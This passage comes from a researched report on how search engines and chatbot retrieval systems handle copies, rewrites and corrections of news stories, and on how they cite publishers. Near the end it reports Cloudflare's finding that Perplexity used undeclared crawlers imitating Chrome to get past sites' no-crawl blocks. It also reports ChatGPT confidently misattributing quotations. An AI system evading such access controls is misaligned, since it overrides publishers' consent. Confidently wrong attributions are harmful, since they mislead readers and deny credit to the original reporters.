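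Some of the other signals may favour the original. Stox's list in *Google Uses ~40 Canonicalization Signals* includes where content was first published or seen, and a site's history of copying. Stox works for Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, and Illyes and Scott named neither signal in those interviews. Google does try to prevent copies from taking over. Notes from a 2019 Google conference, collected by Search Engine Roundtable, put this first among the aims of canonicalization, ahead of user experience and site owners' stated preferences. Scott called a hijacking the "most dire case" of a wrong choice and said that his team acts on such cases very quickly, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Difference Between Clustering & Canonicalization* (2024).

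Google says that unlicensed copies rarely become canonical, and that when one does, the owner can ask the site's host to remove the page or file a copyright request to have Google remove it from the results. Google doesn't publish a count of these cases, and owners can't report a takeover they don't notice.

Licensed copies are a harder problem because the owner has agreed to them. Search Engine Land's *Google explains why syndicators may outrank original publishers* covered a 2019 complaint by an executive at the publisher Condé Nast that Yahoo's syndicated articles were appearing above or instead of the originals in Google's Top Stories. Google used to advise publishers to have their partners either block indexing of the copies or add a canonical tag that identifies the original. In May 2023 it stopped recommending the tag, which Search Engine Land noted at the time had not always kept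 copies from outranking their originals.

Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, explained the change in posts reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Details SEO Guidance For Content Syndication Partners* (2023). Canonical tags are meant for near-duplicate pages, but a syndicated article often appears on a page with a different layout and different related stories. Sullivan said that Google identifies original content "all the time", but conceded that this is harder when another prominent news organisation has permission to publish it.

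According to Search Engine Roundtable, publishers objected that blocking was a "huge ask" because it would require new contracts and deprive the partner of search traffic to articles it had paid for. They also thought Google should be able to work out for itself who had written an article.

In December 2025 Bing instead recommended that publishers ask partners for a canonical tag "when agreements allow", or license only excerpts with a link to the full article. A newspaper that wants to follow both companies' advice might ask the portal for a canonical tag and a tag that blocks indexing. Stox warns against using both, because they contradict each other and Google usually follows the canonical tag. Relying on the canonical tag could bring back the uncertainty that blocking was meant to remove.

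Neither measure is sure to control what a chatbot retrieves. One of the tags that Google suggests to syndication partners addresses only Google's crawler, so a copy that carries it may be missing from Google but still available to other search systems. Bing says that many language models draw on its index or on other search indexes. In its warning about outdated pages, Bing also says that the models themselves group near-duplicates, but it doesn't explain how or give measurements. Even without such grouping, a model may use an outdated page. If the index contains only the portal's copy of the pool story, a model that relies on that index has no other version to choose.

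Corrections can be slow to separate from the versions they replace. According to PPC Land, Google updated its guide in July 2026 to say that pages may stay in the same cluster for up to two weeks after their owner changes them. Pages separate faster when the difference is clear and significant, so a one-digit correction would not separate as quickly.

### When a large site copies a small one

Choosing by authority makes sense because most duplicates don't involve rival publishers. Stox cites an estimate by Illyes that about 60 percent of the web is duplicate content, and thinks most of it has technical causes, such as one article appearing at several addresses on the same site. The site's owner then keeps the links whichever address is chosen, and a rule that picks a well-linked, secure page is convenient for everyone.

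Availability is another reason. Dulitz and colleagues welcome copies because a document remains accessible when one server shuts down. A page that many others link to is also more likely to be on a site that loads quickly and stays online, although links measure this only indirectly. Stability is useful too, because if two pages with scores of 48 and 50 swapped places with every small change, searchers would get different links to identical text from week to week.

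Suppose the small-town newspaper's page has a score of 12 and three sites copy it. A scraper with a score of 3 can't replace it, so the rule protects the newspaper from weak copies. Another scraper with a score of 14 also fails, because the difference is only 2. The portal, with a score of 60, easily replaces the newspaper. To regain its place, the newspaper would again need a score above 72, six times its present score, and its reporter's work at the council meeting would not count towards that.

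For a reader who wants to know what the article says, the result is acceptable as long as the two texts match, since the portal's page will probably load. The newspaper, however, loses visitors before ranking begins. Illyes stressed that choosing a canonical page is separate from ranking, which means the page that isn't chosen is never ranked against pages on other sites. Google's *Canonical* confirms that only the canonical address of a duplicate set can be indexed.

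On Tuesday, the newspaper corrects its figure. The corrected page is new and at a new address, so it has few links and is unlikely to replace the portal's old text if the two share a cluster. The stability that was an advantage while the texts matched now hurts the reader as well, because it keeps the wrong figure in place.

Authority is therefore a reasonable way to choose among identical pages, but it can't determine which of two differing pages is right. Publishers can reduce the harm with a contract that requires the portal to block indexing or copy corrections promptly, though small publishers usually have the least power to insist on either.

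### Private collections and the order of arrival

Companies and public bodies also build retrieval-augmented systems on their own documents, which may have no links to count. Many of these systems remove duplicates as they add documents to the index. A common method is to compare each new passage, or chunk, with those already in the index and drop the new one if it is too similar, so the version indexed first is kept.

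Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang (2026) propose a more elaborate filter of this kind, CACD, in *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*. For each new passage *A*, CACD finds the five kept passages with the closest embeddings. A cross-encoder, a model that processes two texts together, then estimates the probability that *A* duplicates each of them. A probability of 0.8 or more normally counts as a vote to drop *A*, and 0.2 or less counts as a vote to keep it. If there is no majority, CACD keeps *A*.

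For probabilities in between, a second measure decides, the New Information Score. When the cross-encoder processes a word *j* of a kept passage *B*, it spreads its attention over the words of *A* as weights *p*(*i* | *j*) that add up to one. CACD computes how evenly the weights are spread:

*H*(*j*) = −Σᵢ *p*(*i* | *j*) log *p*(*i* | *j*)

CACD divides *H*(*j*) by log |*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of words or word pieces in *A*, and averages the result over all the words of *B*. The average is near 1 when attention is spread evenly and near 0 when it concentrates on a few words. CACD treats a value near 0 as a sign that one passage explains the other. If the value is 0.8 or higher, the vote is to keep *A*.

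Attention can be concentrated even when two passages disagree. If the kept passage gives the cost as $2.4 million and the new one gives $1.4 million, the model may well connect the two figures strongly, and the score would then count the old figure as explained by the new one. The formula also averages over the words of the kept passage, so it measures what the old text has that the new one lacks, which is an odd way to decide whether to keep the new one. A new passage that repeats all of an old one and adds a correction could get a low score and be dropped. CACD gives passages of more than 300 characters some protection from this, but not when the score is below 0.3.

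Le Huy and colleagues compared CACD with simpler filters on 2,067 passages from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions. They split the passages into chunks in 18 ways and measured recall, the share of the relevant text that a search finds after filtering.

| Filter | When it drops a new passage | Dropped | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0% | 0.714 |
| Exact match | Same text, ignoring capitals and spacing | 0.63% | 0.715 |
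| MinHash | High overlap in short runs of characters | 0.86% | 0.715 |
| Entity match | Exactly the same named entities | 6.37% | 0.706 |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine similarity above 0.8 | 8.40% | 0.712 |
| CACD | Majority vote of the nearest kept passages | 9.75% | 0.700 |

CACD drops the most passages and loses the most recall, though only 1.4 percentage points. Le Huy and colleagues suggest that part of the loss may come from discarding passages outright, including any details that no other passage contains. The test covers a single dataset, where Wikipedia paragraphs seldom appear in both an outdated and a corrected version, so it shows little about what happens when versions disagree.

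The entity filter should keep the corrected cost in the pool story if it recognises amounts of money, because $1.4 million is a new item. Embedding similarity would probably drop the correction, since changing one digit changes an embedding very little. But the entity filter would drop an independent report that happened to mention exactly the same people, places and amounts.

Suppose a library builds a chatbot from news articles and uses a filter that treats all five versions of the pool story as duplicates, keeping only the first one loaded. The filter keeps the portal's copy if the library loads the articles from oldest to newest, or Wednesday's machine rewrite if it loads the newest first. Either way, it drops Tuesday's correction, the only version with the right cost.

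Google's patented system can revise its choice because it stores several members of each class and their scores, whereas a filter that deletes the later passage would have to load the documents again. But the owner of a private collection often knows facts that Google has to guess, such as which department issued a document and which version is in force. If the library loads publishers' corrected articles first and unlicensed copies last, the same filter will keep the right figure.

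## Why a copy can score higher than its original

Duplicate removal doesn't catch every copy, because rewrites share too little wording with their originals and some private collections have no filter. The remaining versions are ranked against each other for every question they can answer, though the original won't be among them if its owner has blocked the crawler. The usual scoring gives the original no advantage, and a rewrite that is shorter, gives the answer sooner and has a newer date can easily rank higher.

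### Scoring one passage at a time

A dense retriever searches by embeddings. A neural network turns the question *q* into a vector *h*(*q*) and each passage *p* into a vector *h*(*p*), and the score is their dot product:

*s*(*q*, *p*) = *h*(*q*) · *h*(*p*)

If the question and passage vectors both have length one, their dot product is their cosine similarity. The system computes the passage vectors when it builds the index, so a new question requires only one new vector and a fast comparison.

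The formula uses only the text of the question and the passage. The publisher, address and date are usually in separate fields, so they don't affect the score, and neither do the link-based scores that help to choose canonical pages. A date inside the text would not solve the problem, because the retriever scores each passage separately, without comparing its date with the others.

To see how a rewrite can score higher than its original, suppose a vector has only four numbers, measuring how much of a passage is about the cost of the pool repairs, the council meeting, the pool's history and the building work. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings. The example averages the vectors of a passage's sentences, just as some retrievers average the vectors of its words.

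The question "What will the pool repairs cost?" has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). The newspaper's passage has two sentences on the council meeting, one on the pool's history and one on the cost, so its vector is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) and its cosine similarity to the question is 0.41. The rewrite gives the cost in its headline and again in its first sentence, adds one sentence on the council and leaves out the history. Its vector is (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0) and its similarity is 0.89, more than twice the original's, although the rewrite contains less information.

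The portal's copy has the same text as the newspaper's passage, so it also scores 0.41. The corrected article gets the same score if its editor's note ends up in another passage, because the first number in the vector measures how much the passage is about the cost, whether the figure given is $1.4 million or $2.4 million. A real embedding would change a little with the figure, but not in a way that indicates which one is right.

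*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of passages that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each test. Retrievers scored a passage higher if the answer sentence came first, if that sentence appeared without the rest of the article, or if the passage used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" instead of "United States".

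A further test combined several of these effects. In each pair, one passage repeated the name in the question but lacked the answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8 percent of pairs. The best of them, ReasonIR-8B, has eight billion parameters, so using a large model doesn't remove the problem. But few real articles surround the answer with unrelated sentences. A story that opens with a long council debate is a milder case, so its disadvantage is probably smaller.

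### Are machine-written versions ranked higher?

A rewrite may also score higher because a machine wrote it, even if it keeps the order and length of the original. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) called this source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts from SciFact and 109,739 Wikipedia passages from NQ320K, with no instruction except to rewrite the text. They gave each rewrite the same relevance label as its original, then searched the originals and rewrites together.

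When Dai and colleagues searched the human passages and the machine rewrites separately, the retrievers did about equally well on both, so the rewrites were not simply better answers. When the two were mixed, the rewrites tended to rank higher. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced this with four retrievers. On SciFact, the retriever ANCE put the human version of a relevant passage first for 15.3 percent of queries and the machine version first for 24.7 percent. On NQ320K, the figures were 22.2 and 29.1 percent.

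Both studies divide the difference between the human and machine scores by their average. For ANCE on SciFact, this gives (15.3 − 24.7)/20 = −47 percent, where a negative number means that machine versions rank higher. Across the four retrievers, the gap ranged from −7 to −52 percent for first place, but only from −2 to −21 percent when the measure covered the top five places. A system that passes five results to its language model will therefore often include both versions, while one that uses only the first result is more affected by the gap.

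#### The perplexity explanation

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attributed the bias to perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity. When they had Llama 2 rewrite passages with less randomness, perplexity fell and the average score from ANCE rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on three datasets.

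The rewrites might also differ slightly in meaning, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, a variable that changes the suspected cause but has no other effect on the outcome. Their instrument was the source *S*, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text. The first step predicts perplexity *P* from the source, and the second predicts the retriever's score *R* from the predicted perplexity *P̂*:

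*P* = *β*₁*S* + error,  *R* = *β*₂*P̂* + error

A negative *β*₂ means that lower perplexity raises the score. In 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, *β*₂ was negative and statistically significant.

A negative *β*₂ doesn't settle why machine versions score higher. Because the instrument has only two values, *β*₂ equals the average difference in score between machine and human versions divided by their average difference in perplexity. It will be negative whenever machine versions have lower perplexity and higher scores on average, even if the higher scores come from something else, such as more specific words. The method works only if the source affects the score through perplexity alone, and machine text differs from human text in other ways too.

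Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Many retrievers start as language models trained to fill in missing words. Under three simplifying assumptions, changes to a passage's embedding that make the passage's words easier to predict also raise its score for a relevant question. One assumption is that training for retrieval leaves the link between embeddings and word prediction intact.

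Their correction, called Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), estimates *β*₂ from 128 training examples and subtracts the perplexity effect from each score:

*R*′ = *R* − *β*₂*P*

Suppose *β*₂ is −0.005, an original scores 0.80 with a perplexity of 12, and its rewrite scores 0.82 with a perplexity of 6. The corrected scores are 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86 and 0.82 + 0.03 = 0.85, so the original moves ahead.

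In tests, CDC usually lowered retrieval quality by less than two points, but its effect on bias was hard to control. On general web queries, it changed ANCE's bias from −21 to +35 percent. On a collection of scientific papers, all six retrievers ended up favouring human text, four of them by more than 20 percent. On medical papers about Covid-19, all six still favoured machine text. The correction can therefore replace one bias with another, and it would also rank a clumsy human copy above a fluent original.

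#### The effect of training on relevance labels

Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. Most earlier studies tested only finished retrievers, many of which were trained on this set. The table gives the relative difference for first place.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
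|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +20% | −26% | +18% | −23% |
| E5 | −117% | −38% | +51% | −17% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11% | −76% | −96% | +7% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8% | −71% | −91% | −5% |

Before MS MARCO training there was no uniform bias. Afterwards, machine versions ranked higher in seven of eight cases. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the training consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but in three cases it greatly weakened or reversed an existing bias towards machine text. The AugTriever results on SciFact are also weak evidence. After the training, those models put a relevant passage first for fewer than 10 percent of queries, down from more than 45 percent, so the measured bias comes from about 30 queries.

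Other training data had different effects. All four models favoured human text by 33 to 96 percent after training on the human version of NQ320K. Training Contriever on the machine version instead moved its bias from +96 to −50 percent, so it favoured machine text.

A larger study by Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, supports the training explanation. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and compared how many of the top five places went to human and machine passages, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels all favoured machine text on every dataset, although not every difference was statistically significant. Five general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. For example, GTE favoured machine text on 13 datasets, BGE on seven and BCE on two.

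Huang and colleagues also trained three unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO, and the bias shifted towards machine text. On MS MARCO's own passages, Contriever went from +0.28 to +0.01, where +1 would mean that human passages fill all five places. Their explanation is that passages labelled as relevant are more predictable and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut to relevance will then give rewrites a higher score:

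*s*(*q*, *p*) ≈ score for meaning + score for style

To test this, researchers changed the irrelevant passages used in training. When these were passages labelled as relevant to other queries, style distinguished relevant from irrelevant passages less well, and the average bias was −0.02. When they came from the whole collection, the bias was −0.10 to −0.11. The smaller bias came with poorer retrieval, so reducing bias may conflict with retrieving well.

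They also found a remedy that needs no retraining. It averages the difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions to find a common direction *n*, scaled to length one, and removes that part from every passage vector *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*

On five datasets, this left 10 to 67 percent of the average bias in place, depending on the retriever. It reduces the effect of style but doesn't identify the original.

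#### How much of this holds now

Perplexity seems to explain at most a small part of the bias. Xion and Nejdl counted how often the more predictable version of a passage got the higher score. If perplexity drove the bias, this should happen in well over half of the pairs, but the rate stayed near 50 percent and was only 42 percent for untrained Contriever on SciFact. Their measure may be noisy, because it attaches a word predictor from one model to the altered encoder of another. But Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of only about −0.03 between perplexity and score over 57.6 million query-passage pairs, so perplexity accounts for roughly a thousandth of the variation in scores. The much stronger correlations in *Perplexity Trap* come from averages, which hide how much individual passages vary.

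The bias is well established for retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels, most of which date from 2020 to 2023. Current general-purpose embedding models may not share it, since results for older ones are mixed and none of these studies of source bias tested a retriever newer than about 2024. The rewriting model also affects the size of the gap. For five of the six retrievers that Wang and colleagues tested on SciFact, the gap was smaller with rewrites by GPT-4 than with those by Llama 2. To find out whether its own system has the bias, a company would have to rewrite a sample of its documents and test the copies against the originals.

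Word-matching search has no fixed bias of this kind. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four such methods on human passages and rewrites by Llama 3. Human passages ranked higher for queries written by people, and machine passages ranked higher for queries that GPT-4 had rephrased. These methods score a passage higher when its words match the query's. Chatbots often write their own search queries, so machine rewrites may have an advantage in this kind of search too.

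### Newer dates in the reranker

A copy nearly always has a later date than its original. If the reranker is a language model and the passages include their dates, the later date can raise the copy's score.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 129 search queries. Each model first ranked 100 passages without dates. The researchers then added invented dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the model rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten became later by 0.8 years for Qwen2.5-72B in one collection and by 4.8 years for LLaMA3-8B in the other. A shift of 4.8 years means that the new top ten had an average rank of about 10 in the first ranking, compared with 5.5 for the original top ten.

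This experiment probably overstates the effect of dates. The oldest dates were all at the top, so moving any lower passage into the top ten would make the top ten newer, even if the move were random. Random moves would also make the bottom of the list older and leave the middle about the same, which is the pattern the researchers found. Ranking the passages again with identical dates, or with the dates in the opposite order, would distinguish the effect of dates from random reordering, but the study doesn't report doing this.

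A second experiment used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Each model chose one passage, and Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. Qwen2.5-72B reversed its choice in 9 percent of pairs, Qwen2.5-7B in 12 percent, LLaMA3-70B in 21 percent and LLaMA3-8B in 25 percent. Some of these reversals may also be close decisions that any added text would have changed. The larger model in each family was less sensitive. Newer models may be less sensitive still, but the researchers tested none later than the 2024 generation.

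In the pool story, a preference for newer pages would help Tuesday's correction outrank the portal's Monday copy, as a reader would want, but it would help Wednesday's rewrite even more. A scraper can also easily put today's date on an old text, as the Nota site did with a two-year-old story about day care in Utah.

### Crowding

Suppose a system gives its language model five passages, and four are versions of the pool story with the wrong figure. That leaves room for only one of the correction, the council's minutes and the report from the next town. Each of the four may be a reasonable choice when judged alone, since all of them answer the question.

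Exact repeats are rare in well-kept collections. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Schelpe (May 2026) found that 0.16 percent of 22.2 million passages from the academic benchmark BeIR were character-for-character repeats. Across the top 30 results for each of 327 queries, repeats averaged less than 0.1 percent, and the worst list had about one.

Schelpe also built a collection of 1,526 passages from successive versions of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers and from a question-and-answer site. Only 1,383 were unique, and removing the repeats cut the text by 24 percent. Schelpe chose these sources because they contain repeated text, so the figure shows that this much repetition can occur in a company's archive of document versions, but not how common it is. The paper's most striking number, 80 percent, is for chat histories that are resent with every message,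 not for retrieval. Schelpe's company, Corbenic AI, has an interest in the subject because it develops a filter for repeated text.

Identical passages are the smallest part of the problem. In 13,197 messages from chatbot users, exact matching classed 5.8 percent as duplicates, while MinHash, which also detects near-copies, classed 31 percent as duplicates. For news, the share of articles with a near-copy at another outlet, 18.9 percent, is a better guide to crowding than either of Schelpe's collections.

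Even correct copies waste places among the retrieved documents. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave language models up to five documents about invented events, which the models could not have known from training. A stronger model could find the answer from any one of the documents. Adding exact copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, but adding documents of other kinds, such as a blog post beside a news story, improved correctness by 17 to 47 percent. The tested models had only 1 to 12 billion parameters and the documents never contradicted each other, so the results could differ for larger models or conflicting documents.

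### Reranking for variety

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is a common remedy for crowding. It fills the places one by one and lowers a passage's score if it resembles one already chosen:

*MMR*(*p*) = *λ* · sim(*p*, *q*) − (1 − *λ*) · max sim(*p*, *p*′)

Here sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine, and the maximum is over all passages *p*′ chosen so far. The designer sets *λ* between 0 and 1. When *λ* is 1, MMR ranks passages by relevance alone, and lower values give more weight to variety.

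The pool example needs one more passage. The next town's report has one sentence on the cost, one on the council and two on the building work, so its vector is (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.5). Its similarity is 0.41 to the question, 0.55 to the rewrite and 0.50 to the newspaper's passage. The newspaper's passage has a similarity of 0.73 to the rewrite. With *λ* = 0.5, the rewrite takes first place because nothing has been chosen yet and its relevance is highest. The remaining places go as follows:

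| Passage | Relevance | MMR for second place | MMR for third place | MMR for fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next town's report | 0.41 | **−0.07** | already in | already in |
| Portal's copy | 0.41 | −0.16 | **−0.16** | already in |
| Newspaper's first version | 0.41 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Scraped copy | 0.41 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Newspaper's correction | 0.41 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.30 |

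The report from the next town moves up to second place, which is the intended effect. Four passages tie for third place, and the portal's copy takes it only because of how the example breaks the tie. The other three then drop to −0.30, since they match a chosen passage exactly in this simple model. The council's minutes could take fourth place with a relevance of only 0.30, as long as their similarity to every chosen passage is below 0.89.

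MMR has removed the repetition, but kept the rewrite and the portal's copy and pushed down both of the newspaper's pages, including the only one with the right cost. The formula penalises whichever version comes second. A designer who wants the original or the correction has to add information about owners and versions, for example by grouping the copies first and then choosing one from each group.

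Independent reports can lose places too. The measurements on news articles showed that, with real embeddings, such reports can be nearly as similar to an article as its rewrites are. The next town's report would then receive almost as large a penalty as another copy, and an irrelevant page about a different pool could take its place.

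## Which version is cited, and who gets the credit

After ranking the passages and writing an answer, a system still has to choose which pages to link to. If it links to a copy, the copy's publisher gets the visit and often the credit. The Tow Center has twice tested whether chatbots can trace a text to its publisher, and both times it found links to copies.

### The Tow Center's two tests

In November 2024 the centre took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave ChatGPT's new search function a quotation from each article, and asked where it came from. The testers chose quotations for which Google or Bing returned the source in the first three results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), ChatGPT's answers were partly or wholly wrong for 153 of the 200 quotations, and only seven answers included any expression of doubt.

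For one quotation from a New York Times feature about an endangered whale species, ChatGPT cited DMS Retail, a website that had republished the whole article without credit. The Times, which was suing OpenAI, had blocked all of the company's crawlers. But MIT Technology Review allowed the crawler, and ChatGPT still cited a syndicated copy instead of the magazine's original, so blocking can't be the only cause. Mat Honan, the magazine's editor in chief, said he had also seen ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google cite rewrites in place of the original reporting.

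ChatGPT could give different answers to the same question. When asked twice about a Washington Post quotation, it first attributed the quotation to the New York Times, with the wrong date and no link. The second time, it identified the right article and gave a working link. The results are based on one attempt per quotation and ten quotations per publisher, so they are very uncertain for any single publisher.

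In the second test, in February 2025, CJR gave 200 excerpts to each of eight tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It counted more than 60 percent of the answers as incorrect, with rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

The Texas Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity but still lost some links to copies. Perplexity Pro, the paid version, cited syndicated copies for three of the ten Tribune excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. USA Today had opted out of ChatGPT's search, but its text still reached ChatGPT through a Yahoo News reprint.

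CJR gives no total for links to copies, and many of the errors were of other kinds, such as the 154 Grok 3 citations that led to error pages. The result of three out of ten comes from a single publisher, which is too small a sample to estimate how often copies are cited instead of originals.

OpenAI called the first test "atypical" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology. The centre replied that it had described its method and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. OpenAI has a point about the task, since few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to find out who published it. After the second test, OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citations and Microsoft said it respects robots.txt, but neither company addressed the specific findings.

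### What newer models link to

The companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the error rates describe 2024 and early 2025. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested newer models with a different task. In late February 2026, they asked GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published that month. These were each company's cheaper models, and all had web search switched on.

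When the question was simply about the topic, 52 percent of the responses linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. The outlet that had published the article fared worse, with naming rates between 1 and 16 percent depending on the model. Bridgman and Owen then tried questions that named the outlet and asked for citations:

| Model | Links to a Canadian news site, ordinary question | Links, outlet named and citations requested | Names the outlet, same request |
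|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is technically possible and that omitting them is a design choice. The last column probably makes naming sources look easier than it is, because the question already contained the outlet's name and the model only had to repeat it. The linking rates are a better guide, and they rose for ChatGPT and Grok but not for Claude or Gemini.

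The audit can't show how often a copy was cited instead of its original. It counted links to any Canadian news site, so a link to a portal's reprint would count the same as a link to the newspaper that did the reporting.

### Closed originals and open copies

A paywall can have the same effect as a blocked crawler, leaving an open copy as the only version available. In the pool story, the possibilities are as follows:

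| Newspaper's page | Portal's copy | Version that a chatbot can retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Either |
| Closed | Open | The portal's copy |
| Open | Closed | The newspaper's page |
| Closed | Closed | The scrape or the rewrite, if either is open |

The newspaper controls only the first column, so if it opts out alone, the story stays available to chatbots and the credit goes to a copy. The newspaper does best in the row where its own page is open and the portal's is closed, but that requires the portal's cooperation, and a scraper's copy could still be cited instead. Keeping the story out of chatbots altogether would require every site with a copy to close that copy to them.

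Opting out of Copilot hurts a publisher more than some other opt-outs do, because Copilot uses the same crawler as Bing. A publisher that blocks this crawler also disappears from Bing's ordinary search results. None of the 20 publishers in the second Tow Center test had blocked it.

Paywalls seem to have little effect on whether a story's content reaches an answer. In the Canadian audit, responses covered the distinctive reporting of 64 percent of the articles from paywalled outlets and 70 percent of those from free ones. Bridgman and Owen attribute this to the free versions that news agencies, aggregators and social media supply. But a free page about the same event may also be a competitor's own report rather than a copy, and the audit doesn't distinguish between them. Some models also cited paywalled addresses directly and reproduced long passages word for word, so their search tools may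 have got past the paywall.

From outside, it is hard to tell whether a system ignored a block or found a copy. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the magazine blocked its crawler. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts that it should not have been able to reach. Text on other sites could explain both results. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that Perplexity also answered questions about Cloudflare's own test sites, which were closed to all bots. Copies are a less plausible explanation there, because presumably nobody had copied the test sites. Cloudflare also observed Perplexity using a browser identity that imitated Chrome when its declared crawler was blocked. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has a commercial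 interest in such findings.

There is a good case for citing some copies. When a portal republishes an article under licence, the newspaper has agreed to it, usually for money or a wider audience. A reader without a subscription can check the answer against the portal's page, but would see only the headline of the paywalled original. None of this applies to DMS Retail or to the scraper in the pool story.

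The publisher's name matters even to readers who don't follow the link. Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people who used AI for news, and all of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher. Some trusted an answer because its citations included names such as CNN, often without clicking, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026). If the citation names only the portal, these readers won't credit the local newspaper whose reporter wrote the story. A system could avoid much of this by linking to the open copy and naming the newspaper beside it, at least where the portal's credit line survives.

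### Reddit's test post

A lawsuit by the discussion site Reddit involves another kind of copy, the snippets Google displays in search results. Reddit licenses its content to Google and OpenAI. SerpApi, a company that sells data taken from search results, says in a court filing that since July 2024 Reddit has given Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and given everyone else one that forbids it. As a result, SerpApi says, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access to new Reddit conversations. Rijo (2026) describes the filing in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*.

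In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes a test of how Perplexity was getting Reddit's text. Reddit created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was not accessible elsewhere on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the text of the post. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or its co-defendants must have taken it from Google's results pages.

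If the post was as isolated as Reddit alleges, the experiment is strong evidence that the text came through Google. Neither the experiment nor the complaint identifies which company collected the text.

Unlike USA Today, Reddit got the credit. According to the complaint, Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told the company to stop using its content. Reddit says it lost licence fees and control over who uses its users' posts and how. A correct link therefore doesn't show that the source agreed to the use or was paid for it.

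Mike Masnick makes nearly the opposite complaint in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). He argues that Perplexity found Reddit posts and linked to them, as search engines have always done. He also points out that Reddit's users still own what they write and that Reddit only has a licence to it. By the ownership test, the original of most posts belongs to neither company.

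Perplexity called the suit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with OpenAI and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. In January 2026, Perplexity told the court that buying scraped data is not in itself illegal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). SerpApi says it has operated "transparently and lawfully" for eight years.

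On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the case against SerpApi and Perplexity to continue. The main claims rest on a US law against bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Here that measure is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated visitors away from its results pages. The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person can read. The judge compared it to a facial-recognition lock that opens a door for residents but not for visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also found it plausible that Perplexity had run the queries itself, which would make it more than a buyer. He dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, and one about tools that enable copying.

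At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. A Californian court had dismissed a similar claim by Google against SerpApi, partly because Google said too little about its licences in its complaint.

SerpApi filed antitrust counterclaims in August over Reddit's separate rules for Google. The judge has paused the exchange of evidence on those counterclaims while he considers Reddit's motion to dismiss them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits. He has also let the main claim against Oxylabs proceed. Perplexity now argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech is a defence. The case continues without AWMProxy, which Reddit couldn't locate.

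### Corrections and deletions that don't reach the copy

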